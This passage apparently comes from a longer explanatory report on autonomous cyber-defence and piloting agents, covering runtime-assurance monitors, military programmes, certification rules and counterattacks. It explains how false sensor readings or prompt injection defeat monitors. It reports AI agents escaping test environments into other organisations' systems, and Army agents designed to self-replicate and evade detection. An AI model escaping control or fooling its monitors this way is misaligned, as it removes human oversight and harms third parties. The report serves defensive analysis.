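Operators can give the agent certain powers for a fixed time and renew them whenever they make contact. Suppose the operators have a 30% chance of getting through in any ten minutes. If the powers last an hour, there is a 12% chance that they will expire before the next renewal. If the powers last two hours, the chance falls to 1.4%, but a faulty agent can do damage for twice as long.

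A jammer can make the agent's powers expire only by blocking the link for the whole period, which takes more effort than a short burst and makes the jammer easier to locate. The agent needs a clock that the attacker can't change. If the clock relies on satellite signals, a spoofer might end the agent's authority early or extend it. Each renewal also needs a counter, as the drone swarm's sensor reports do.

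#### Orders fixed beforehand

Fixed orders fit Kott's approach because they are easy to test and don't require a communications link. But people have to write them without knowing what will happen, and the Patriot's overly broad missile criteria had the same problem.

These rules work better together. A drone might have fixed orders to continue for ten minutes and then return home. A cyber-defence agent that is cut off could keep the power to block suspicious connections until contact is restored, but lose the power to wipe a computer after an hour. Some powers shouldn't have a time limit. A piloting agent, for example, has to keep control until the aircraft has landed.

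### Project Griffin: thresholds, a kill switch and undo

The US Army is now building defensive agents for networks that its staff can normally reach, which is an easier problem. Its pilot programme, Project Griffin, aims to create a system called IRON that reads data from the Army's network sensors and responds to attacks. IRON will act automatically when hostile behaviour meets specified thresholds, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*.

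DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* describes the controls that the Army asked for in August 2026:

- Administrators can set and adjust confidence thresholds, which determine how strongly the system responds.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels of response within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses the commands that agents have triggered.
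- An audit trail records every action.

The planned responses cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. It makes sense for the agent to need more confidence for some responses than for others. Suppose a successful attack does 50 units of harm. If a mistaken firewall block does 2 units, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above 2/52, or about 4%. If a mistaken patch could crash an important server and do 50 units, the threshold should be 50%. These thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is accurate, so that about nine in ten of the alerts it rates at 90% are real.

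If the kill switch takes three seconds to work, an agent that makes ten decisions a second could make 30 more before it stops. The undo function could then reverse a command such as a firewall block, but not the effects of any message delay the block had caused. Both controls also need a working connection, so the Army couldn't rely on them in a vehicle whose radio is jammed.

In October, the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The Army hasn't settled how much freedom to give the agents. Its principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, talks about agents that respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that he also acknowledged unresolved policy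 and legal questions.

### Task Force Lexington: people still carry the risk

US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about eight to ten people, in April 2026 to build AI agents. By August, the command was using 17 groups of agents to search the Pentagon's network for threats every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*.

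Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent had been allowed to take on risk for itself. His staff meet every day to decide the agents' limits and which risks a person should judge. He called this a "delicate dance" because the agents work much faster than people.

A commander can accept responsibility for an agent's actions without being able to stop them in time. Eubank's description suggests that people assign and oversee the missions, but Eubank doesn't specify whether a person approves each action. The agents retrain after making a mistake, so operators need to test each new version.

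### The case for machine speed and the reply

The Army argues for more autonomy mainly because attackers are speeding up. In April 2026, it invited 14 technology executives to a tabletop exercise about a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a scenario in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. Eubank argued that just helping human defenders wouldn't be enough. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, he said that advances he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

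Théron and Kott (2019) had made a similar case in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, though they thought agents like AICA were at least 10 to 15 years from everyday military use.

The exercise is weak evidence that attacks outpace people, because its designers assumed that they would. Still, the argument has become more convincing since the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, because attackers can now use their own AI agents, and a defender who needs ten minutes to approve a firewall block may be too late.

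Critics can reply that a fast agent also makes mistakes faster, and that it gives attackers something new to exploit. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would leave it more exposed. In 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

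*The Law of Stop* argues more generally that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. It says regulators should therefore require controls outside the agent that don't need its cooperation and that restrict what it can do before anyone has to stop it. This matters especially for a platform out of radio contact, because a restriction on board still works when a kill switch at headquarters doesn't.

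Speed and human control conflict less when the fast action is temporary. An agent could immediately block a suspicious connection for five minutes while a person decides whether to extend the block. If nobody answers, the block expires, which limits the harm from a mistake but may give a real intruder another chance. This arrangement is reasonable for a staffed network, but on a platform that is out of contact for hours, the agent would have to keep renewing the block itself.

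These controls are also less useful when agents attack than when they defend. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents showing that the military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. The Army can reverse a bad firewall rule on its own network, but it may be unable to undo what an agent has done to someone else's.

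## Which engineering limits contain an agent's mistakes?

Before a vehicle leaves, engineers can limit what its agent is able to do, because operators can't correct the agent if they can't reach it. Engineers can add a monitor that takes over when the vehicle gets too close to danger and prevent the agent from taking some actions.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify, such as a neural network, by making something simpler responsible for safety. The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts:

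- The complex controller drives or flies the vehicle in normal conditions. Nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The monitor watches for an imminent breach of a safety limit.
- The backup controller can do much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the vehicle safe.
- The switch gives control to the backup when the monitor demands it.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) explains the usual rule, which is based on the "recovery region", the set of all states from which the backup can always keep the vehicle safe. The switch has to happen at the edge of this region, because beyond it even a perfect backup may fail.

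Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup simply brakes. It takes half a second to act and then slows the car by 6 m/s², so the car needs

d = vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

to stop. The monitor must take over before the gap falls below 43 metres. If it checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the limit should be at least 45 metres.

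The monitor only compares two distances, so it works the same way whether the piloting agent failed to brake because it misread a sign or because an intruder took it over. Engineers can test that comparison far more thoroughly than they can test a neural network.

The calculation still depends on the road. On a wet surface where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 77 metres. Engineers could set the limit at 77 metres for all conditions, but then the monitor would often interrupt safe driving on dry roads. They could instead have the car estimate its grip and recalculate the limit as it drives, which takes more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to combine the benefits of both by doing most of the analysis in advance and adapting the result to current conditions. It also gives the vehicle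 several backups, since one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot.

### How a false distance defeats the monitor

The comparison is only as accurate as the measurement of the gap. The next table shows what happens if the monitor uses the 43-metre limit and something else goes wrong.

| Situation | True gap when the monitor takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading, dry road | 43 m | The car just stops in time |
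| Reading 20 m too long | 23 m | The car hits the obstacle at 56 km/h |
| Correct reading, but the car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 43 m | The car hits the obstacle at 42 km/h |
| Reading 20 m too short | 63 m | The car brakes 20 m too early |

In the second case, the monitor, switch and backup all work as designed. If the piloting agent uses the same distance sensor as its safeguard, one false reading defeats both. Some designs have this weakness. In the drone described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), for example, the complex controller and the backup receive the same sensor data.

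The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type. If the agent relies on a camera, the monitor could use radar. A second identical camera would help if the first broke, but the same glare or software flaw could mislead both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in particular, because copies of them tend to fail together.

A cautious monitor would use the shorter of its two sensors' gap readings. Suppose each sensor badly overstates the gap on one approach in 1,000 and badly understates it on another. If the errors are independent, both sensors overstate the gap on only one approach in a million, but needless braking doubles to about two in 1,000. An attacker who wants the car to brake also needs to fool only one of the two sensors.

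*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers learned software that adjusts a mobile network within 10 milliseconds to one second. There is no time to examine each of the software's decisions, so engineers verify only the fallback and the condition for switching to it. However, an attacker who can falsify the network's measurements can make the switching condition give the wrong result without touching the software.

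The monitor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that if the monitor and backup share an operating system with the complex controller, one crash can stop all three. The design in *S3A* (2012) puts the monitor and backup on a separate chip. A small chip needs extra space and power, but that seems reasonable on anything larger than a hand-launched drone.

### The ground-collision system on fighter jets

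The best evidence from operational use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. Here the complex controller is a human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had already added six warning systems to the aircraft without improving the accident rate, because a warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early.

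Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system works out the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors, and scans the map ahead for the highest points. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. When that path is about to meet the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

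Automatic ground collision avoidance applies the braking rule in three dimensions, with much tighter timing. Test pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so engineers designed the system to take over when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. An earlier takeover would be safer in a real emergency but would interrupt deliberate low flying. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, which makes sense if pilots switch off a system that annoys them.

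Engineers also had to decide whether the pilot could overrule the recovery. In an earlier test programme, pilots could at first always overrule it. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes Mark Skoog, who found that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude during an override lasting 0.3 seconds. The test team came to accept giving pilots less authority. On the F-16, pilots can still disable the system and can pull harder than it does.

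Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, but the figures are believable because the system acts so late that few of these pilots could have recovered alone. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a controllable F-16 flies into the ground. That claim is much harder to check because a count of saves doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent.

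One such failure happened in South Korea in May 2023, when an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, while in cloud. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the fault corrupted the navigation data, so the pilot's main horizon display gave false readings without any failure message. Auto GCAS needed the same data and didn't operate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) adds that the pilot also lost all outside communication. He ejected at 710 feet and survived.

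The pilot needed an automatic recovery because his instruments were wrong, but the same errors made the recovery unavailable. The system at least detected that it had failed. False satellite signals might be worse, because the system could use a plausible but wrong position and check the wrong part of its map.

A sensor can fail when a safety monitor needs it. In December 2020, an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed in Michigan, killing its pilot, who had become disoriented at night. The aircraft's ground warning system relied on a radar altimeter on its belly, which was outside its working range in the steep, banked dive. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) concludes that the pilot would have received no warning from the system. Auto GCAS might have saved him, but that isn't certain because the aircraft had also lost its satellite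 signals and he was trying to realign its inertial navigation system.

Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy is about to install it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned policy in the safety system itself. This loses one of the main advantages of runtime assurance unless something simpler checks the policy's output.

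### A gentler takeover, tested in flight

Auto GCAS takes control abruptly. A newer system, Guardrails, blends in its correction as the aircraft approaches a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents had flown in mock dogfights.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, which is its backup manoeuvre. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, that the aircraft would have along the way. The backup's share of control is then

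λ = e^(−βh),

where β sets how quickly the share rises. At the limit, h is zero and the backup has full control. With β at 0.01 per metre, a figure chosen for illustration, the backup would have 5% of the control with 300 metres to spare, 37% with 100 metres and 61% with 50 metres.

In September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. Guardrails passed all 14 tests, and the aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or entered the forbidden airspace. But it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, and it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor.

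The g-force overshoots matter because the method comes with a mathematical proof of safety. That proof applies to a simplified aircraft, treated as a single point in still air with controls that respond in a simple way. The real controls were more complicated. Engineers can add a margin to allow for this, but the proof doesn't give its size, so they have to find it by testing.

Guardrails and Auto GCAS supervised people in these cases, not AI pilots. In principle, the monitor works the same way whether a person or an AI is flying, but an AI pilot might approach the limits far more often or learn to rely on the monitor to save it. The Air Force Research Laboratory warns human pilots against a similar over-reliance.

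### HACMS: keeping an intruder away from flight control

A monitor limits the damage from a bad command, while isolation stops an intruder from sending it. DARPA tested isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012 and ran for several years. Its test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

Engineers divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer into compartments. The camera software ran in one of them, on an ordinary copy of Linux. A very small operating-system kernel called seL4 ran beneath the compartments and controlled what memory each one could use and which others it could send messages to. DARPA then gave a team of professional hackers full control of the camera's compartment. They could crash the camera software, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or interfere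 with flight control.

In 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked it. The attacks compromised some of its systems but didn't affect the flight.

Within its scope, the mathematical proof of the seL4 kernel is stronger evidence than a failed attack, which shows only that one team didn't find a way in. Researchers proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, whatever the programs above it do, and that the specification keeps compartments apart when engineers have set the permissions correctly. They assumed that the processor works as documented, that the start-up code is correct, and that devices such as network cards can't bypass the kernel to write to memory. The proof doesn't rule out every timing leak, in which one program learns something from how long another takes.

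No one proved that the helicopter would make good decisions, either. If an attacker gives the piloting agent a false position, the agent sends a harmful command, and the kernel delivers it because it comes from the correct compartment. An intruder who took over a cyber-defence agent with administrator access to every compartment could also undermine the separation between them.

### Limits on the agent's powers

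#### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs. An agent might be allowed to read every log and block messages from the media system, but not to restart the brake controller. If a kernel like seL4 enforced those permissions, the agent couldn't restart the controller even if a prompt injection persuaded it to try.

Limiting an agent's actions can prevent it from doing everything a defender might need. If an intruder gets into the brake controller, the agent can only raise an alarm or block the controller's messages, and the malware stays until a mechanic removes it. Engineers can reduce this problem by splitting the work among several agents with different permissions, as Co-Decyber did, though the agents then need time to coordinate.

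#### Reversible actions first

An agent can try a temporary block before it wipes a computer. Suppose that when the alarm is false, the block does 1 unit of harm and the wipe does 50. When the alarm is real, the wipe always works, but the block fails 30% of the time and gives the intruder two more seconds. If the intruder does 5 units of harm a second, trying the block first adds an average of 3 units of harm in a real attack. It is the better choice if

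(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3 < (1 − p) × 50,

where p is the probability that the attack is real. This holds until the agent is about 94% sure. If the intruder does 100 units of harm a second, the extra harm rises to 60 units and the threshold falls to 45%. Mild responses therefore suit slow attacks, and a fast one may leave no time for them.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what the vehicle is doing, so engineers should classify actions by their physical effects rather than by whether the software has an undo command.

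#### A cap on isolation

Engineers can cap the number of parts an agent may isolate at once, for example at two. The cap limits the damage from a broken detector or an attacker who triggers false alarms. But in the AICA battlefield scenario, malware took over three systems, so an agent with a cap of two would have to leave one of them connected. An attacker could also use up the cap by faking suspicious messages from two harmless parts, then attack through a third.

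Capping shutdowns by function would be better than capping their total number. For example, a vehicle with two radios could have a physical switch that lets only one be off at a time. This would prevent two radio agents from shutting down both radios, even if the agents couldn't communicate with each other. An intruder who had compromised both radios could still use one, which may be acceptable if the crew needs to call for help.

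#### Staged updates

Releasing an update to a few vehicles first limits the harm from a faulty one, but leaves the others unprotected for longer. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 vehicles and an update has a 1% chance of disabling every vehicle that receives it. Updating the whole fleet at once disables 100 vehicles on average. If the update instead goes to 100 vehicles on the first day, 900 more on the second and the rest on the third, and any fault shows up on the first day, it disables one vehicle on average.

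Suppose the update fixes a flaw that attackers are using to take over 0.1% of unprotected vehicles a day. The delay lets them take over about 19 more vehicles, so the staged release is still much better. At 1% a day, the delay lets them take over 189 more, and updating the whole fleet at once would be better. The break-even rate is about 0.5% a day. An operator can rarely estimate these numbers well during an attack, so it makes sense to agree on an emergency procedure beforehand.

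### Monitors for learned and language-model controllers

In a classic Simplex design, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this proof, so the backup can be a neural network. In their case study, the design provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. For the car in the earlier example, a similar design would check whether the car could still stop after each proposed command. If it couldn't, the car would follow the last braking plan that had passed the check.

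Recent work extends the idea to systems that use language models and other large general-purpose models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "capability" from its "authority". A model may be good at proposing where a drone should land, but it has authority over the drone only while the monitor's conditions hold. *GURU* (2026) applies this to a hierarchy of learned agents. A rules engine decides whether to use an agent's answer or one from a validated program, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft.

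These designs work best when engineers can express safety as a number, such as a gap in metres. A cyber-defence agent's actions are harder to check because whether blocking a connection is safe depends on what the connection is for, and no simple formula can determine that. The fallback action is also less obvious. A car can usually brake, but it isn't safe to leave a compromised computer alone or to disconnect it.

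*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with this problem in cloud computing, where AI agents propose changes to the infrastructure. A gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but its judgement of what a change means is still probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses an independent evaluator to decide whether a language model's proposed action is acceptable and to report the first check the action fails. It is a tool for testing industrial advice and doesn't have the guarantees of a verified monitor. CyberLLM's guard has similar limits because it also relies partly on a language model's judgement.

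*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) argues that communication networks still lack a runtime-assurance layer, and that assurance is much harder when several controllers act independently, as the two radio agents do.

### What no monitor can catch

A monitor can enforce only the limits that people have written for it. Most monitors for self-driving cars check for collisions and similar local dangers, so a car that drove safely to the wrong city would pass every check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds checks on whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These checks would catch more mistakes, but they wouldn't detect that a police drone was following the wrong car unless the monitor had its own way to recognise the right one.

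A monitor also can't detect a deception that fits all of its evidence. Adding a separate sensor makes such a deception harder, but an attacker who can make both sensors give consistent false readings will still get past the monitor.

Some dangers begin outside the recovery region. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres a second, the car can't stop in time, whoever is in control. After a half-second delay, the backup would slow the car only to about 18 metres a second before impact.

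Other harms don't involve movement. A deceived agent could send a convoy's route to the enemy while the vehicle stays in its lane at a safe distance from the truck in front. A monitor that checks only the vehicle's driving would not intervene, and no backup controller could get the information back.

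## What do laws and certification rules require?

Legislators don't seem to have written any law specifically for cyber-defence agents on vehicles, so an agent falls under the rules for the system it runs on. The same software might need official approval in a car, be almost impossible to certify in an airliner and need no special review on a military network.

### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155, the main rule on car cybersecurity, applies in countries that have adopted it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, where it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Before selling a model, the manufacturer must show that it manages cyber risks throughout the model's life and that the car has measures to detect and prevent attacks. The regulation doesn't specify how a car should respond to an attack, so a manufacturer could use an agent trained by machine learning, a fixed set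 of responses or an alert to a security centre.

Manufacturers must also tell the approval authority about changes that affect a model's cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. An agent that retrained itself on the road would change its behaviour without any update for the authority to assess. Neither regulation bans such an agent outright, but a manufacturer would probably struggle to get it approved. Manufacturers can more easily record attacks, retrain the agent centrally and release the result as an ordinary update, but this leaves cars exposed to a new attack for longer.

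In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They come in two forms:

- UN Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs. An official notice from the United Nations (2026) explains that such a regulation binds every party to the underlying agreement that doesn't object or opt out.
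- A parallel technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This is the version that matters for the United States, which isn't a party to the first agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own cars.

Regulation 185 may not be in force yet. Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but that seems early because Regulation 155 took seven months.

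Under the new rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitoring continues after the cars are on sale (S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*).

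A safety case suits learned software fairly well because it doesn't require anyone to explain each number in a neural network. But it depends on good evidence, and millions of miles of ordinary driving provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Regulators can also withdraw permission later, as California did when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways.

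### Aircraft

Civil aviation regulators in Europe and the United States accept an industry standard called DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. Engineers write down what the system must do and break this into detailed requirements. They then trace each requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements, and test both. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every decision in the code.

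Tracing requirements to code works badly for a learned policy. An engineer can trace a rule such as "don't lower the landing gear above 200 knots" to a few lines of code, but a neural network's ability to recognise a runway is spread across millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Testing every line doesn't help much either. The network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications, so processing a single picture may run nearly all of it without showing how the network would handle another picture.

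Testing alone cannot make up for this either. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying non-stop about 340 years.

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are both working on alternatives to the ordinary certification rules. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and starts with the first kind. EASA's 2024 guidance covers models trained in advance to assist people or work with them. It doesn't cover learning in flight or reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the learned cyber-defence agents tested so far. EASA made its first formal proposal for AI requirements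 in November 2025. The ordinary certification rules still apply, because a roadmap or guidance paper doesn't replace them.

For now, runtime assurance looks like the most practical way to get a piloting agent approved, because engineers can certify the monitor and backup by the usual methods. It helps less with cyber-defence agents. Military aircraft go through the armed forces' own airworthiness checks instead of civil certification.

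### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the armed forces and the rest of the department. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

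Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some supervised defences against fast attacks are exempt, as are systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would presumably include an autonomous jammer. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive makes it difficult for a weapon to learn during a mission, although it doesn't ban learning. After initial operational tests, any further change requires checks that the weapon's critical safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms can require another senior review. Developers also have to show that they can reprogram the software quickly. People can meet both requirements by retraining and testing a weapon between missions, but an agent can't meet them by retraining itself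 while out of contact.

None of these requirements apply to purely cyber agents. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and unarmed platforms, so both exclusions would apply to an AICA agent on a supply truck. An agent on an armed drone is harder to classify. The agent is still a cyber capability, but the drone must be tested for resistance to hacking, and testing it without the agent, which can shut down the drone's parts, would make little sense.

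#### A revision that is overdue

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

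People disagree about what the new version of the directive should do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite. Senator Gallego (2026) worries that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgment. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the phrase about human judgment into law (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

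These proposals are mostly about weapons that kill people. CSIS would include any military agent whose actions can lead to "a kill or to destruction". That might cover an agent that wrecks a computer, but only if the Pentagon also removed the exclusion for cyberspace. The president's memorandum may separately apply to cyber agents because, according to CSIS, it requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems and isn't limited to weapons.

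### Infrastructure

Operational technology is the computing that controls physical equipment such as pumps, power stations and railway signals. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems, with agencies from several other countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, plan for AI failures, and not let large language models make safety decisions.

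This is sensible for a water plant with staff on site but less useful for a platform that nobody can reach.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the rules for those industries. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that cybersecurity rules assume human attackers, operators whom investigators can identify, and attacks that proceed one step at a time. It finds that agents working continuously and in large numbers make all three assumptions less reliable.

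Csernatoni and Pawlak also want Europe to depend less on American models. When they wrote in July 2026, a US export-control order had effectively disabled two of Anthropic's models for all customers. A European operator whose defensive agent relied on one of those models could have lost the agent without any attack or fault.

### Where defence ends

An operator can generally remove malware from its own vehicle, because it has the right to decide what runs there. But breaking into the attacker's computer can be illegal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage somebody else's computer without authorisation, and has no general exception for victims who retaliate. Many other countries have similar laws.

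The table applies this to actions that an agent might take for a private operator in the United States.

| Action | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Delete malware from its own vehicle | Lawful |
| Block the attacker's messages at its own radio | Lawful |
| Overwrite a compromised agent on a partner's vehicle | Lawful only with the partner's permission |
| Delete stolen files from the attacker's server | Probably a crime |
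| Disable the machine sending the attack | Probably a crime |
| Jam the jammer | Illegal, because private jamming is banned |

Whether an agent may change another device depends more on permission than on how close the device is. Blue-17, the agent that overwrote its neighbour in an earlier scenario, acted within one army's network. If the neighbour had belonged to an ally, the same action could have been an intrusion. An agent therefore needs an accurate list of the devices it may change, which is hard to maintain because vehicles keep joining and leaving the network.

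Armed forces can have legal authority to attack foreign computers, so criminal law alone doesn't determine whether they may do so. They still have to respect other countries' sovereignty and, in armed conflict, follow the law of war.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme crosses this line. Army Cyber Command wants agents that move through computer networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, quotes public documents that require the software to work "with minimal human oversight", including on systems disconnected from other networks. In one example, the software reaches a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself adapted to each.

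ECHOTRIBBLE's methods resemble those planned for AICA, whose agents would also hide, delete hostile software and, in exceptional cases, copy themselves, but the two programmes differ in whose computers the agents enter. Biddle obtained a document for contractors that describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it, according to a summary of his report in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

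The Army would set some triggers in advance to determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would then report back as little as possible and delete themselves when they finished. This would help them avoid detection, but it would also make them harder to stop and leave less evidence if they attacked the wrong machine.

As a cyberspace capability, ECHOTRIBBLE appears to fall outside Directive 3000.09, so it wouldn't need the senior reviews that an autonomous missile does. Other legal reviews may still apply. The programme is at an early stage. The Army chose one of 65 written proposals on 8 October 2026 but had yet to award a contract. The programme's slides listed a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, which was probably too optimistic.

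### Should agents act outside their own network?

Speed is one argument for letting agents disable an attacking machine, as it is for autonomy in general. Another is that a machine whose attack is blocked can still try another route or victim. If thousands of attacks arrive at once, disabling their source could protect far more systems than blocking each one. The Army's Project Griffin, by contrast, is meant to respond on the Army's own network. After the Army's April exercise, Lieutenant General Eubank told reporters that the command had to decide what risks to accept from agents, Breaking Defense reported.

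The main objection to counterattacks is that the machine sending an attack often belongs to another victim. If an agent identifies the sending machine correctly 99% of the time, but 80% of those machines are hijacked computers with innocent owners, it would counterattack a machine belonging to the attacker only about 20% of the time. Perfect identification would barely improve this, because the agent would still not know who owns the machine or what else it does.

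Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, gave Biddle the example of an enemy who controls an attack through an American water utility. An agent that reached its target through the utility might also disable the utility.

Automatic retaliation can also spread. Suppose two organisations have agents that disable any machine that attacks them. An intruder sends the first agent a single message, forged to look like an attack from the second organisation. The first agent retaliates, and the second responds to this real attack by striking back, without either agent breaking its own rules.

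The case against striking back seems stronger when an agent is out of contact. The agent has little evidence about who owns a distant machine, and it can usually protect its platform by blocking messages or removing malware on board. If the platform would otherwise be lost, the arguments are more evenly balanced, but a private operator still wouldn't have the legal authority to strike back.

People can sometimes authorise a narrow action in advance and leave the execution to software. In an operation that the US Justice Department announced in January 2024, the FBI got court permission to delete malware from hundreds of privately owned American routers that Chinese hackers were using. The FBI first tested its commands on similar routers, and owners could restart their routers to undo the changes that blocked reinfection. The operation took far longer than an agent's response would, but it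 had court approval and a specific target.

### Who is responsible when an agent disables a healthy system?

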